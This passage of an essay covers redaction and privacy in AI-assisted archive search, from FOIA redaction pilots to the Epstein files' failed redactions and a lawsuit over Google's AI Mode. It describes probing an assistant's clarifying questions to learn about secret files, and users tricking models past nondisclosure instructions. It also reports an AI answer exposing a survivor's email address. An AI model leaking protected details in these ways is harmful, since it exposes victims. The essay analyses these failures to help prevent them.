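A filter can only keep or drop a result. The alternative is to give the ranking software the classifier's estimate of how likely each document is to be sensitive, and train it to maximise cost-sensitive DCG directly. Sayed and colleagues compared the two approaches on the Avocado emails and a set of medical abstracts. This combined training did better in eight of nine comparisons. For Holly Palmer's emails, it raised the best score from 84.4% to 90.7%. With a hypothetical classifier that made no mistakes, filtering did better every time. Combined training probably helps because it lets the software treat a doubtful email differently from an obviously private one.

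### One million documents

Even a classifier much better than any of these makes a great many mistakes in a large archive. Suppose that an archive has one million documents, of which 2% are sensitive, and a classifier that catches 95% of the sensitive ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 sensitive documents | 19,000 | 1,000 |
| 980,000 harmless documents | 49,000 | 931,000 |

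The classifier is right 95% of the time, yet it misses 1,000 sensitive documents and withholds 49,000 harmless ones. Harmless documents make up 72% of what it flags because the collection has far more of them than sensitive ones. Library filters had the same problem with health sites.

SARA's T5 filter caught 76% of the emails labelled sensitive and wrongly flagged about 7.7% of the rest, a figure calculated from its published scores. At those rates, the archive would miss 4,750 sensitive documents and withhold about 75,000 harmless ones.

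Whether the 1,000 misses are worse than the 49,000 wrongly withheld documents is another value judgement. They are worse only if exposing a sensitive document does more than 49 times as much harm as withholding a harmless one. McDonald and Oard give example costs for lawsuits, where each side must hand over relevant documents but may withhold confidential legal advice. Handing over a protected document costs $600, four times the $150 cost of wrongly claiming protection for an ordinary one. On those figures, the misses would cost $600,000 and the wrongly withheld documents $7.35 million. But an archivist might reasonably think that publishing someone's diagnosis is far more than 49 times as bad as hiding a routine memo.

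People can correct false alarms much more easily than misses. McDonald and Oard describe an experiment in which reviewers read 151 words a minute unaided and 260 with hints from a moderately accurate classifier. If the documents average 200 words, one person working at the faster speed could check all 68,000 flagged documents in about 22 weeks and release the harmless ones. Finding the 1,000 sensitive ones that weren't flagged would mean reading the other 932,000. A reviewer who checked a random 1,000 of those should expect to find about one sensitive document.

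Practical obscurity won't protect the people in the missed documents, because anyone who searches for a neighbour's name will find the documents that mention that neighbour.

### Questions that give something away

People often don't know what to ask for until someone helps them. *Sensitivity-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Intent Clarification* (Larooij, 2026) gives the example of a library visitor who wants a book on history. The librarian asks which period, then whether the visitor means the Greeks or the Romans, and the visitor remembers a Babylonian king. Officials do something similar when they help people narrow a request under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public ask for federal records. Unlike the librarian, these officials know about documents they are not allowed to disclose.

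An assistant can ask better questions if it searches the collection first, but its questions can then reveal what it found. If a visitor asks the town archive about "trouble during the building of the bridge", the assistant might reply, "Do you mean the scaffolding accident or the bribery inquiry?" A visitor who had never heard of an inquiry now knows there was one, even though the assistant quoted no document. Someone looking for secrets could deliberately ask vague questions to see what options the assistant offers.

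Larooij proposes a research plan for preventing this but has no results yet. The first step is to specify what an attacker knows and wants, and whether the secret is a passage, a document or the existence of a whole collection. The second is to protect the material before it reaches the language model, because users can trick a model into ignoring an instruction not to reveal it. Larooij suggests two methods.

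One approach is to show the model only general descriptions, each of which also fits at least k other documents. The assistant could then ask whether the visitor means "labour and safety" or "money and contracts" without pointing to a particular file. This works badly if every file under a heading concerns the same secret, so someone still has to check the headings.

The other method adds noise, so that the assistant sometimes offers a subject that isn't in the collection. This would be unacceptable in an answer, but does less harm in a question. Suppose that a visitor thinks there is a 10% chance that the archive holds files on a bribery inquiry, and that the assistant offers the subject 90% of the time if it does and 30% of the time if it doesn't. After seeing the subject once, the visitor should raise the estimate to

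(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%

If the assistant generates new noise for each answer, a visitor who asks again and sees the same subject should raise their estimate that it is real to 50%, and to 75% after seeing it a third time. The software would therefore have to choose its false subjects once and keep them, or limit how often people can ask.

The third step is to measure how often attacks succeed and how much the questions still help people find documents. Larooij proposes using SARA and the Avocado emails for this.

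Without waiting for the results, an archive can let the assistant draw its questions only from open records and the public catalogue, or ask about dates and places without searching the restricted files. If the existence of a closed file is not secret, the assistant can tell the visitor that it exists, as the International Council on Archives recommends.

### AI redaction in the US government

Federal agencies have begun to use AI for redaction because they can't keep up with FOIA requests. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, they received a record 1.7 million requests in fiscal 2025, a million more than a decade earlier, and their backlog was the highest ever. The law requires a response within 20 days, but the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request.

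*Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation into AI tools for FOIA requests. Customs and Border Protection is buying one from Google, the Interior Department uses Microsoft's, and the Justice Department uses Veritone's. Employees still review the AI's recommendations.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has published the most detail. In late November 2026 it opened a website that, according to HHS (2026), puts tens of thousands of records in one searchable place. *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches 'radical transparency' website* (Robles, 2026) reported a few days later that the department was also testing AI on Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests. The pilot system searches for records, removes duplicates and proposes redactions with a reason for each.

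HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* reports that in one test the system processed 13,089 pages in just over eight hours and made 148,813 redactions, or about 11 a page. In another, it processed 44,811 pages in just over 19 hours. The department puts the error rate for records submitted for its review at under 5%, and says the system missed no names, personal addresses or identifying numbers in the pages people checked.

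These figures show that the system is fast, but they give little evidence of whether it redacts the right things. HHS doesn't give the number of pages people checked or explain what counts as an error. If the 5% refers to individual redactions, as many as 7,400 of those in the first test could be wrong. Most importantly, the department doesn't report how much harmless text the system blacked out, and a system can remove every name simply by redacting too much.

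HHS says its analysts review and approve every suggestion. Checking the redactions from the eight-hour test at five seconds each would take one person about 26 working days. An analyst under pressure to clear a backlog may well spend less than five seconds on each and approve redactions without really considering them.

David Cuillier, a FOIA specialist at the University of Florida, told the Post that AI could give the government "a very powerful tool for secrecy". In *The US Government Plans To Use AI To Help Redact Documents*, Dent (2026) also warns that agencies might withhold even more. They have an incentive to do so, because a name left in a document embarrasses the agency, while the requester can't see what an unnecessary black bar hides. People made both mistakes when redacting the Epstein files.

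But AI doesn't have to make reviewers more secretive. In the experiment that measured reading speeds, the researchers suggest that hints marking documents as harmless gave reviewers the confidence to release material they would otherwise have withheld. A tool that only proposes redactions gives no such hints, so an agency could ask its supplier for one that also marks passages that seem safe to release.

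In the Knight Institute's article, Adam Marshall, a lawyer who has fought FOIA cases for journalists for more than a decade, proposes that agencies sort tasks by risk. Acknowledging a request or removing duplicates is low-risk because a mistake does little damage, while deciding what to disclose is high-risk. In 2024 a federal advisory subcommittee called for Justice Department guidance on AI in this work, but the department had issued none by the end of September 2026.

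An agency could measure over-redaction cheaply by having experienced staff redact clean copies of a few hundred randomly chosen pages without seeing the AI's suggestions. It could then publish how often the AI hid something the staff released and how often it missed something they hid. HHS could also release the system's reason for each redaction with the document, so that requesters know which redactions to challenge, unless the reason would itself reveal the secret.

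## The Epstein files: failed redaction, lasting copies and AI search

HHS can keep testing its redaction software until it trusts the results. The Department of Justice had only 30 days to prepare its files on Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender who died in federal custody in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. The department missed the deadline, revealed the identities of about 100 of Epstein's victims and then withdrew thousands of documents. By then others had copied the files, and AI assistants could search the copies.

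### Three and a half million pages

The *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2025) ordered the attorney general to publish all the Justice Department's unclassified records on Epstein and his associate Ghislaine Maxwell in a searchable format. The department may redact details that identify victims if it publishes a written reason. It may not hide anything because of "embarrassment, reputational harm, or political sensitivity". The Act permits the redaction of victims' details but does not require it, contrary to CP24's *Epstein survivors sue Justice Department and Google over release of private information* (2026). The Privacy Act of 1974 imposes a firmer duty by forbidding federal agencies, with some exceptions, to disclose a person's records without written consent.

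The US Justice Department released the files in batches between 19 December 2025 and 30 January 2026. The last batch had more than 3 million pages and brought the total to about 3.5 million, out of roughly 6 million, according to JURIST's *US Justice Department inspector announces audit of Epstein files*.

Rye, the researcher who runs the search site epstein-data.com, writes in *Confession* that more than 500 lawyers spent over two months on a two-tier review. If 500 people split 6 million pages over 60 days, each has to read 200 pages a day. In an eight-hour day, that allows 2.4 minutes a page, or about half that if a second person rereads everything.

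Within days of the last release, survivors' lawyers reported thousands of failed redactions. The files showed names, phone numbers, email addresses, photographs and some Social Security numbers. One survivor received death threats. Another told the court that she had never come forward and that the media and others were now harassing her.

The department acknowledged that several thousand pages, roughly one in a thousand, had revealed survivors' identities. As with a classifier in a million-document archive, a low error rate still did great damage because the collection was so large.

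### Two counts of what the department withdrew

On 5 February 2026, officials told a federal judge that they had withdrawn at least 9,500 documents. That figure appears in *Class Action Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Damages* (Erickson, Kramer and Osborne, 2026), which opened a survivor's lawsuit against the government and Google. Later that month, Rye reported that a check of every file's address on the department's website had found 67,784 missing PDFs, about seven times the official figure, and another 23,989 files whose size had changed.

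Both counts could be correct. Officials had earlier given a minimum to a judge who was asking about victims. The scan counted every missing file, whatever the reason, and a broken link doesn't show why a file is missing. Rye says the vast majority of the missing files appear to have contained no information about victims. That claim is harder to establish than the total, because Rye had no official list of victims and relied on an AI model for the analysis.

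The department's procedure could explain some of the gap. CBS News reported that when a victim raises a concern about a document, the department removes the whole file and then decides whether to redact more. Removing the file before reviewing it is sensible, because a name can spread in minutes. But someone has to finish the review and put the file back, and Rye found the 67,784 files still missing in late February.

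### How the redactions failed

The survivor's lawyers allege several failures in the review, but no court has ruled on these claims. The department has blamed human and technical errors and the limits of its review software. Officials also say the errors were limited and that they fixed them when notified, according to To Vima.

- *Inconsistent redaction.* Reviewers allegedly hid some identifying details and left others. House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia, All Oversight Democrats, Demand Answers* (2026) gives the example of an email that listed 32 child victims, with only one name redacted. A retriever needs only one unredacted copy of a name, and investigators copy and forward the same emails many times.
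- *Old redactions that nobody checked.* Some records already had redactions by other agencies or by people in private lawsuits, and the department allegedly accepted these as they were. Someone who redacts a document for a lawsuit may be thinking only of their own client.
- *Black boxes over live text.* A PDF can store the words on a page separately from the shapes drawn on top. If a reviewer covers a name with a black rectangle and leaves the word underneath, a reader can copy the line, paste it into another program and read it. Software that extracts text for an index can do this automatically, so a developer might index a hidden name without noticing. Optical character recognition usually avoids the problem because it reads the page as a picture.
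- *Metadata.* A file's properties can contain text from the original document. If a developer labels each passage with its file's title, a redacted name could end up in the index.
- *Names that readers can rebuild.* Suppose that one document hides a woman's surname but gives her first name and employer, while another hides her first name but gives her surname and the same employer. An assistant that retrieves both can put the name together.
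- *Files that nobody reviewed.* The department allegedly didn't check whole groups of foreign-language documents, or files its software couldn't open. Language models can read many languages, so an assistant may understand documents that the reviewers skipped.

The lawyers also allege that the FBI failed for a long time to tell the department about thousands of pages in its New York office. This was a failure to find records, but pages that turn up late are likely to be reviewed more hurriedly.

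The department had some warning about reversible redactions. In a letter dated 29 January, the day before the largest release, members of Congress complained that readers could easily undo some redactions in the earlier files. The Office of Rep. Sykes published the letter.

### The tools that volunteers built

Volunteers copied the files and built their own ways to search them. Epstein-data.com holds the text of 1.38 million documents, or about 2.77 million pages. Jmail is a searchable database that includes Epstein's emails. Epstein Index, whose pages include *Public Law 119–38*, has entries for people, organisations and documents, graphs their connections and rates the evidence. The site includes a warning that appearing in it doesn't imply guilt.

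These tools help journalists and other readers trace an official or a payment through millions of pages. They also remove the practical obscurity of a survivor whose name the reviewers failed to redact. On the department's site, her name might have been on one page that few people opened. A name search finds that page and every other page that mentions her, and a connection graph could link her to Epstein without explaining that he abused her.

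Commercial AI assistants can use the volunteers' sites as sources too. When Google's AI Mode allegedly confirmed that the survivor who sued was in the files, its answer mentioned Jmail. A volunteer who builds a search page for researchers may therefore also supply text to an assistant with far more users.

### How one operator removed the names

On 21 February, Rye was reading withdrawn documents for an article about what the public had lost. He found victims' real names, phone numbers, home addresses and dates of birth in routine prosecution correspondence. These details had been searchable on his site for weeks.

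Before opening the site, Rye had looked for such details by searching for names from public court filings, known pseudonyms and numbers that looked like Social Security numbers. But he didn't know who most of the victims were, so he couldn't search for their names.

His first three attempts to fix the problem failed:

1. He wrote pattern-matching rules for phone numbers, addresses and victims' surnames. On one long document they made 54 changes, of which 43 were wrong. They deleted case numbers, Epstein's own address and places that happened to share a victim's surname.
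2. He tried named entity recognition, software that picks out the names of people and places. Scanned police forms contained so much garbled text that it produced thousands of false detections.
3. He tried to redact the names of schools. One school appeared more than 500 times, including in court filings and news articles unrelated to any victim.

He then noticed that the documents he had found contained the victims' contact details. He made a list of names and numbers from these details and searched the whole collection for them. The search took 95 seconds and returned more than 4,000 matches in over 400 documents.

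The redaction itself was fairly simple. Rye replaced full names, phone numbers and Social Security numbers wherever they appeared. Dates needed more care, because the same date could be a victim's birthday or the date of a legal settlement, so he checked the words around each one. He made exceptions for people who shared a victim's rare surname. He also had Claude read every matching document for clues that might identify someone without naming her. After about six hours he had redacted some 1,400 pages and removed no documents.

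Searching for known names worked because a match was nearly always right, whereas a pattern for "anything that looks personal" also fits case numbers, schools and Epstein's address. But the search finds only names on the list, so a victim whose name wasn't in the documents Rye had read could still be named on his site. It also misses names that the scanning software misread. If the software had misread 1% of the mentions, the search would have missed about 40. Rye also kept backups of the original pages, so the names remain on at least one private computer.

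The Department of Justice had the list of victims' names from the beginning. Two of the victims' lawyers, Henderson and Edwards, wrote to the court that redaction was "never a complex undertaking", because the department had possessed the names for months. Rye admits that the department also had to look for grand jury material, details of current investigations and documents under court orders, and a list would not have helped much with those. It would not have found faces in photographs either. But searching for those names the day before each release would probably have caught many of the worst failures.

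The deadline is a poor excuse for omitting that search. Congress set an unrealistic date of 19 December, but the department was still releasing files six weeks later, so one more day for the search would have made little difference to the public.

### The lawsuit over Google's AI Mode

On 26 March 2026 a survivor in California sued the United States and Google as "Jane Doe 1", on behalf of about 100 people. Her lawyers describe Google's AI Mode as a feature that splits a question into smaller ones, runs many searches at once and writes a single answer.

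Erickson and colleagues allege that someone asked AI Mode whether the plaintiff's name appeared in the released Epstein files. It allegedly answered yes, cited "unredacted documents and searchable databases like Jmail", and gave her full email address as a link that let anyone write to her with one click. They say AI Mode gave this answer repeatedly and on various devices.

Whoever asked the question already knew her name, but the answer confirmed that she was in the files and added a way to contact her. The part her lawyers quote says she sent several emails in the collection but doesn't say she was a victim, so a stranger could easily take her for one of Epstein's associates. She alleges that strangers accuse survivors of conspiring with him.

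The plaintiff and her lawyers say they notified Google several times in February and March and gave it the URLs of specific pages. They allege that AI Mode produced the quoted answer weeks after her first request, and that Google still had not removed the material when she sued. They also allege that the department took the files off its site but did nothing to make Google or anyone else remove copies.

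Her lawyers say that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity gave no information about victims in similar tests. If so, an assistant can search the web without exposing survivors. But the lawyers don't give the number of tests or all the questions, so this is weak evidence about how the products compare. In June, four more survivors joined the case and the plaintiffs added xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, as a defendant.

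Google did not immediately comment on the lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Epstein Survivor Sues US, Google Over Release of Personal Data*. In August, Google and xAI jointly asked the court to dismiss the case. The government did the same, arguing that the disclosure wasn't wilful, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional*. The plaintiffs can get damages from the government under the Privacy Act only if the violation was intentional or wilful. The minimum is $1,000 each, or $100,000 for 100 people.

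The plaintiff argues that the department chose speed over privacy and planned to correct mistakes afterwards. As evidence, her lawyers quote a letter to Congress in which the deputy attorney general wrote that the department had "erred on the side of over-collecting" and that its document systems had limitations. The letter is better evidence of carelessness than of intent. She also suggests that the exposure may have been retaliation against survivors who had campaigned for the files, but her lawyers offer little direct evidence.

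The claim against Google raises the separate question of whether an AI answer is Google's own speech. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects online services from liability for information that other people provide. Gizmodo's *Epstein Victims Sue Google, Claim AI Mode Exposed Personal Information* discusses how the law might apply. The plaintiff's lawyers try to avoid it by describing the answer as "Google-created content". That description fits the sentences AI Mode wrote better than it fits the email address, which came from the files.

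Google could also point to *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989). A sheriff's department had mistakenly put a rape victim's full name in its pressroom, and a newspaper printed it. The Supreme Court ruled that the victim could not collect damages from the paper. But the newspaper had published the name once, soon after the mistake. Google allegedly kept supplying the plaintiff's details after the government had withdrawn the files and she had explained the harm, so she has a stronger case for holding the company responsible.

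Courts have begun to let claims over AI answers proceed. *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a judge refused in July 2026 to dismiss Robby Starbuck's suit against Google. Unlike Jane Doe 1, who complains that AI Mode revealed true information, Starbuck complains of false statements.

No judge has ruled on whether Google broke the law in her case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jane Doe 1 v. United States of America* covers the case to mid-November 2026. On 28 September, Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi let Google and xAI postpone handing over evidence because she could decide their motion from the written claims alone. She refused the government's similar request, partly because the government alone had some of the relevant facts. The plaintiffs filed an amended complaint on 13 November, which made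 the companies' motion moot, but the companies may file another.

The judge has scheduled a hearing for September 2027 on whether the case can proceed as a class action. That is about 19 months after the plaintiff says she first asked Google to act. Courts may eventually compensate survivors, but they are too slow to be the main way to remove someone's email address from an AI answer.

### What a working takedown would need

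By the time a survivor complains, her name may be in five places, and different people control them:

| Place | What has to happen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Source file | The department replaces it with a properly redacted version | The whole file may stay offline |
| Copies | Each site's operator redacts its copy | Operators don't have the list of names |
| Index | Search companies delete the passages and any vectors made from them | Each copy has a different address |
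| Cache | Companies delete saved pages and saved answers | The victim can't see what they have saved |
| Generated answer | The assistant stops linking her to the files | A careless refusal can confirm that she is in them |

The department was right to start with the source, but withdrawing a file there doesn't remove the copies. Its officials could also send corrected files to the operators of the main volunteer sites. They should do so privately, because a public list of withdrawn documents helps anyone who still has the old ones. Rye refuses to identify the documents in which he found names because he doesn't want "to draw a map". Yet he publishes an inventory of all 67,784 missing files, which could help people find those documents. If all 400 or so documents with names were among the missing files, about one in 170 of those files would contain a victim's name, compared with one in 3,450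 in the whole collection.

Removing pages from a search index one address at a time works badly. If six sites each host the 400 documents that mention a survivor, she has to report 2,400 addresses, and a seventh site can make the documents searchable again. The search company therefore needs a rule that covers every page connecting her name with the Epstein files. A rule for her name alone would also hide pages about other people with the same name.

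Such a rule requires the company to know her name. Jane Doe 1 says she contacted Google herself, so this isn't an obstacle in her case, but somebody has to give the company a list of the victims who haven't come forward, and it would be disastrous if that list leaked. In August, the judge approved an agreement between the parties about the class members' identities, so a court can at least supervise how companies handle the names.

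The hardest part may be wording the refusal. If the assistant says it can't discuss someone because she is a victim, it reveals the fact the rule should protect. Even a vague refusal reveals this if the assistant refuses only for survivors and answers "no" for everyone else. It should give the same reply about every private person, for example that it doesn't say whether private individuals appear in these files.

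Erickson and colleagues say Google could have excluded particular documents, filtered out survivors' contact details, and adjusted AI Mode so that general questions about Epstein didn't bring up victims. The filter is the most useful of these measures, because it would have removed the plaintiff's email address whichever site it came from. Adjusting AI Mode for general questions would not have helped her, since the question in her example contained her name.

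She also wants the court to make Google remove every document that identifies a victim. Google can't redact a page on someone else's website, so it would have to hide the whole page, including anything about officials or Epstein's associates. That would repeat the department's mistake of removing whole files. Blocking only her name and contact details in answers would protect her while hiding much less other information, though readers could still find the page through ordinary search results. Google could also stop showing the page in searches for her name but keep it in searches on other subjects.

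Someone also has to check that a takedown worked. New copies keep appearing, so the company could ask its assistant the same few questions about each survivor every week, under strict confidentiality. The Justice Department's inspector general is auditing how the department handled the release, and the office's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Compliance* lists concerns raised after publication among its subjects.

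### The public interest in the files

Many survivors wanted the files released. RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, welcomed the vote in Congress as an unprecedented day for survivors (*Epstein Files Transparency Act*). The records also bear on how the government treated Epstein. In November 2026 the House Oversight Committee concluded that the authorities could have prevented his crimes after 2005 if not for "repeated failures" by police and prosecutors, PBS News reported in *4 key findings in the Jeffrey Epstein report* (2026). The Republican-led committee also criticised the Trump administration's handling of the release, according to Newsday's *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026).

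Almost none of this requires a survivor's name, let alone her email address. A reader can learn what prosecutors knew in 2005 from a memo that calls her "Victim 7". German archivists redact secret police files according to the role a person plays in each document. This would help with harder cases, such as someone who is a victim in one document and recruited other girls in another. The public has a stronger claim to know about the recruiting than about the abuse she suffered.

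The public loses much more when the department removes whole files, partly because the department has an interest in what they contain. Critics complained that it at first withheld some FBI documents that referred to allegations against President Trump. In a letter, the Office of Sen. Murkowski objected that several records had disappeared "without explanation". The department says it has released every document the Act requires, but CBS News' *What's missing from the Epstein files?* found numerous gaps. When officials remove a file without giving a reason, readers can't tell whether the officials are protecting a victim or themselves.

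The Act was supposed to prevent this uncertainty, and in August 2026 the department published a notice of its report to Congress on what it had released, withheld and redacted. However, *The Justice Department Wrote Down How to Make the Epstein Files Disappear* (Rye, 2026) quotes a January protocol that told reviewers to move on, without considering redactions, if they judged a document irrelevant. A reviewer who wrongly judged a document irrelevant could therefore keep it from the public without anyone choosing a legal ground for withholding it.

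The volunteers' copies let outsiders notice that files were missing and read what the department had taken down, but they also kept survivors' names in circulation. An order to destroy every copy would protect the survivors, but it would leave the department with the only record of what it had published. Rye's repair has gaps, but it is a better model because it removed the names and kept the documents.

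The department could put a page at each broken link, like an archivist's withdrawal sheet, giving the date of removal, the general reason and the deadline for finishing the review. The reason would have to be as broad as "privacy", and the department would need to use the same page for files about witnesses and bystanders, so that the page didn't reveal which files were about victims.
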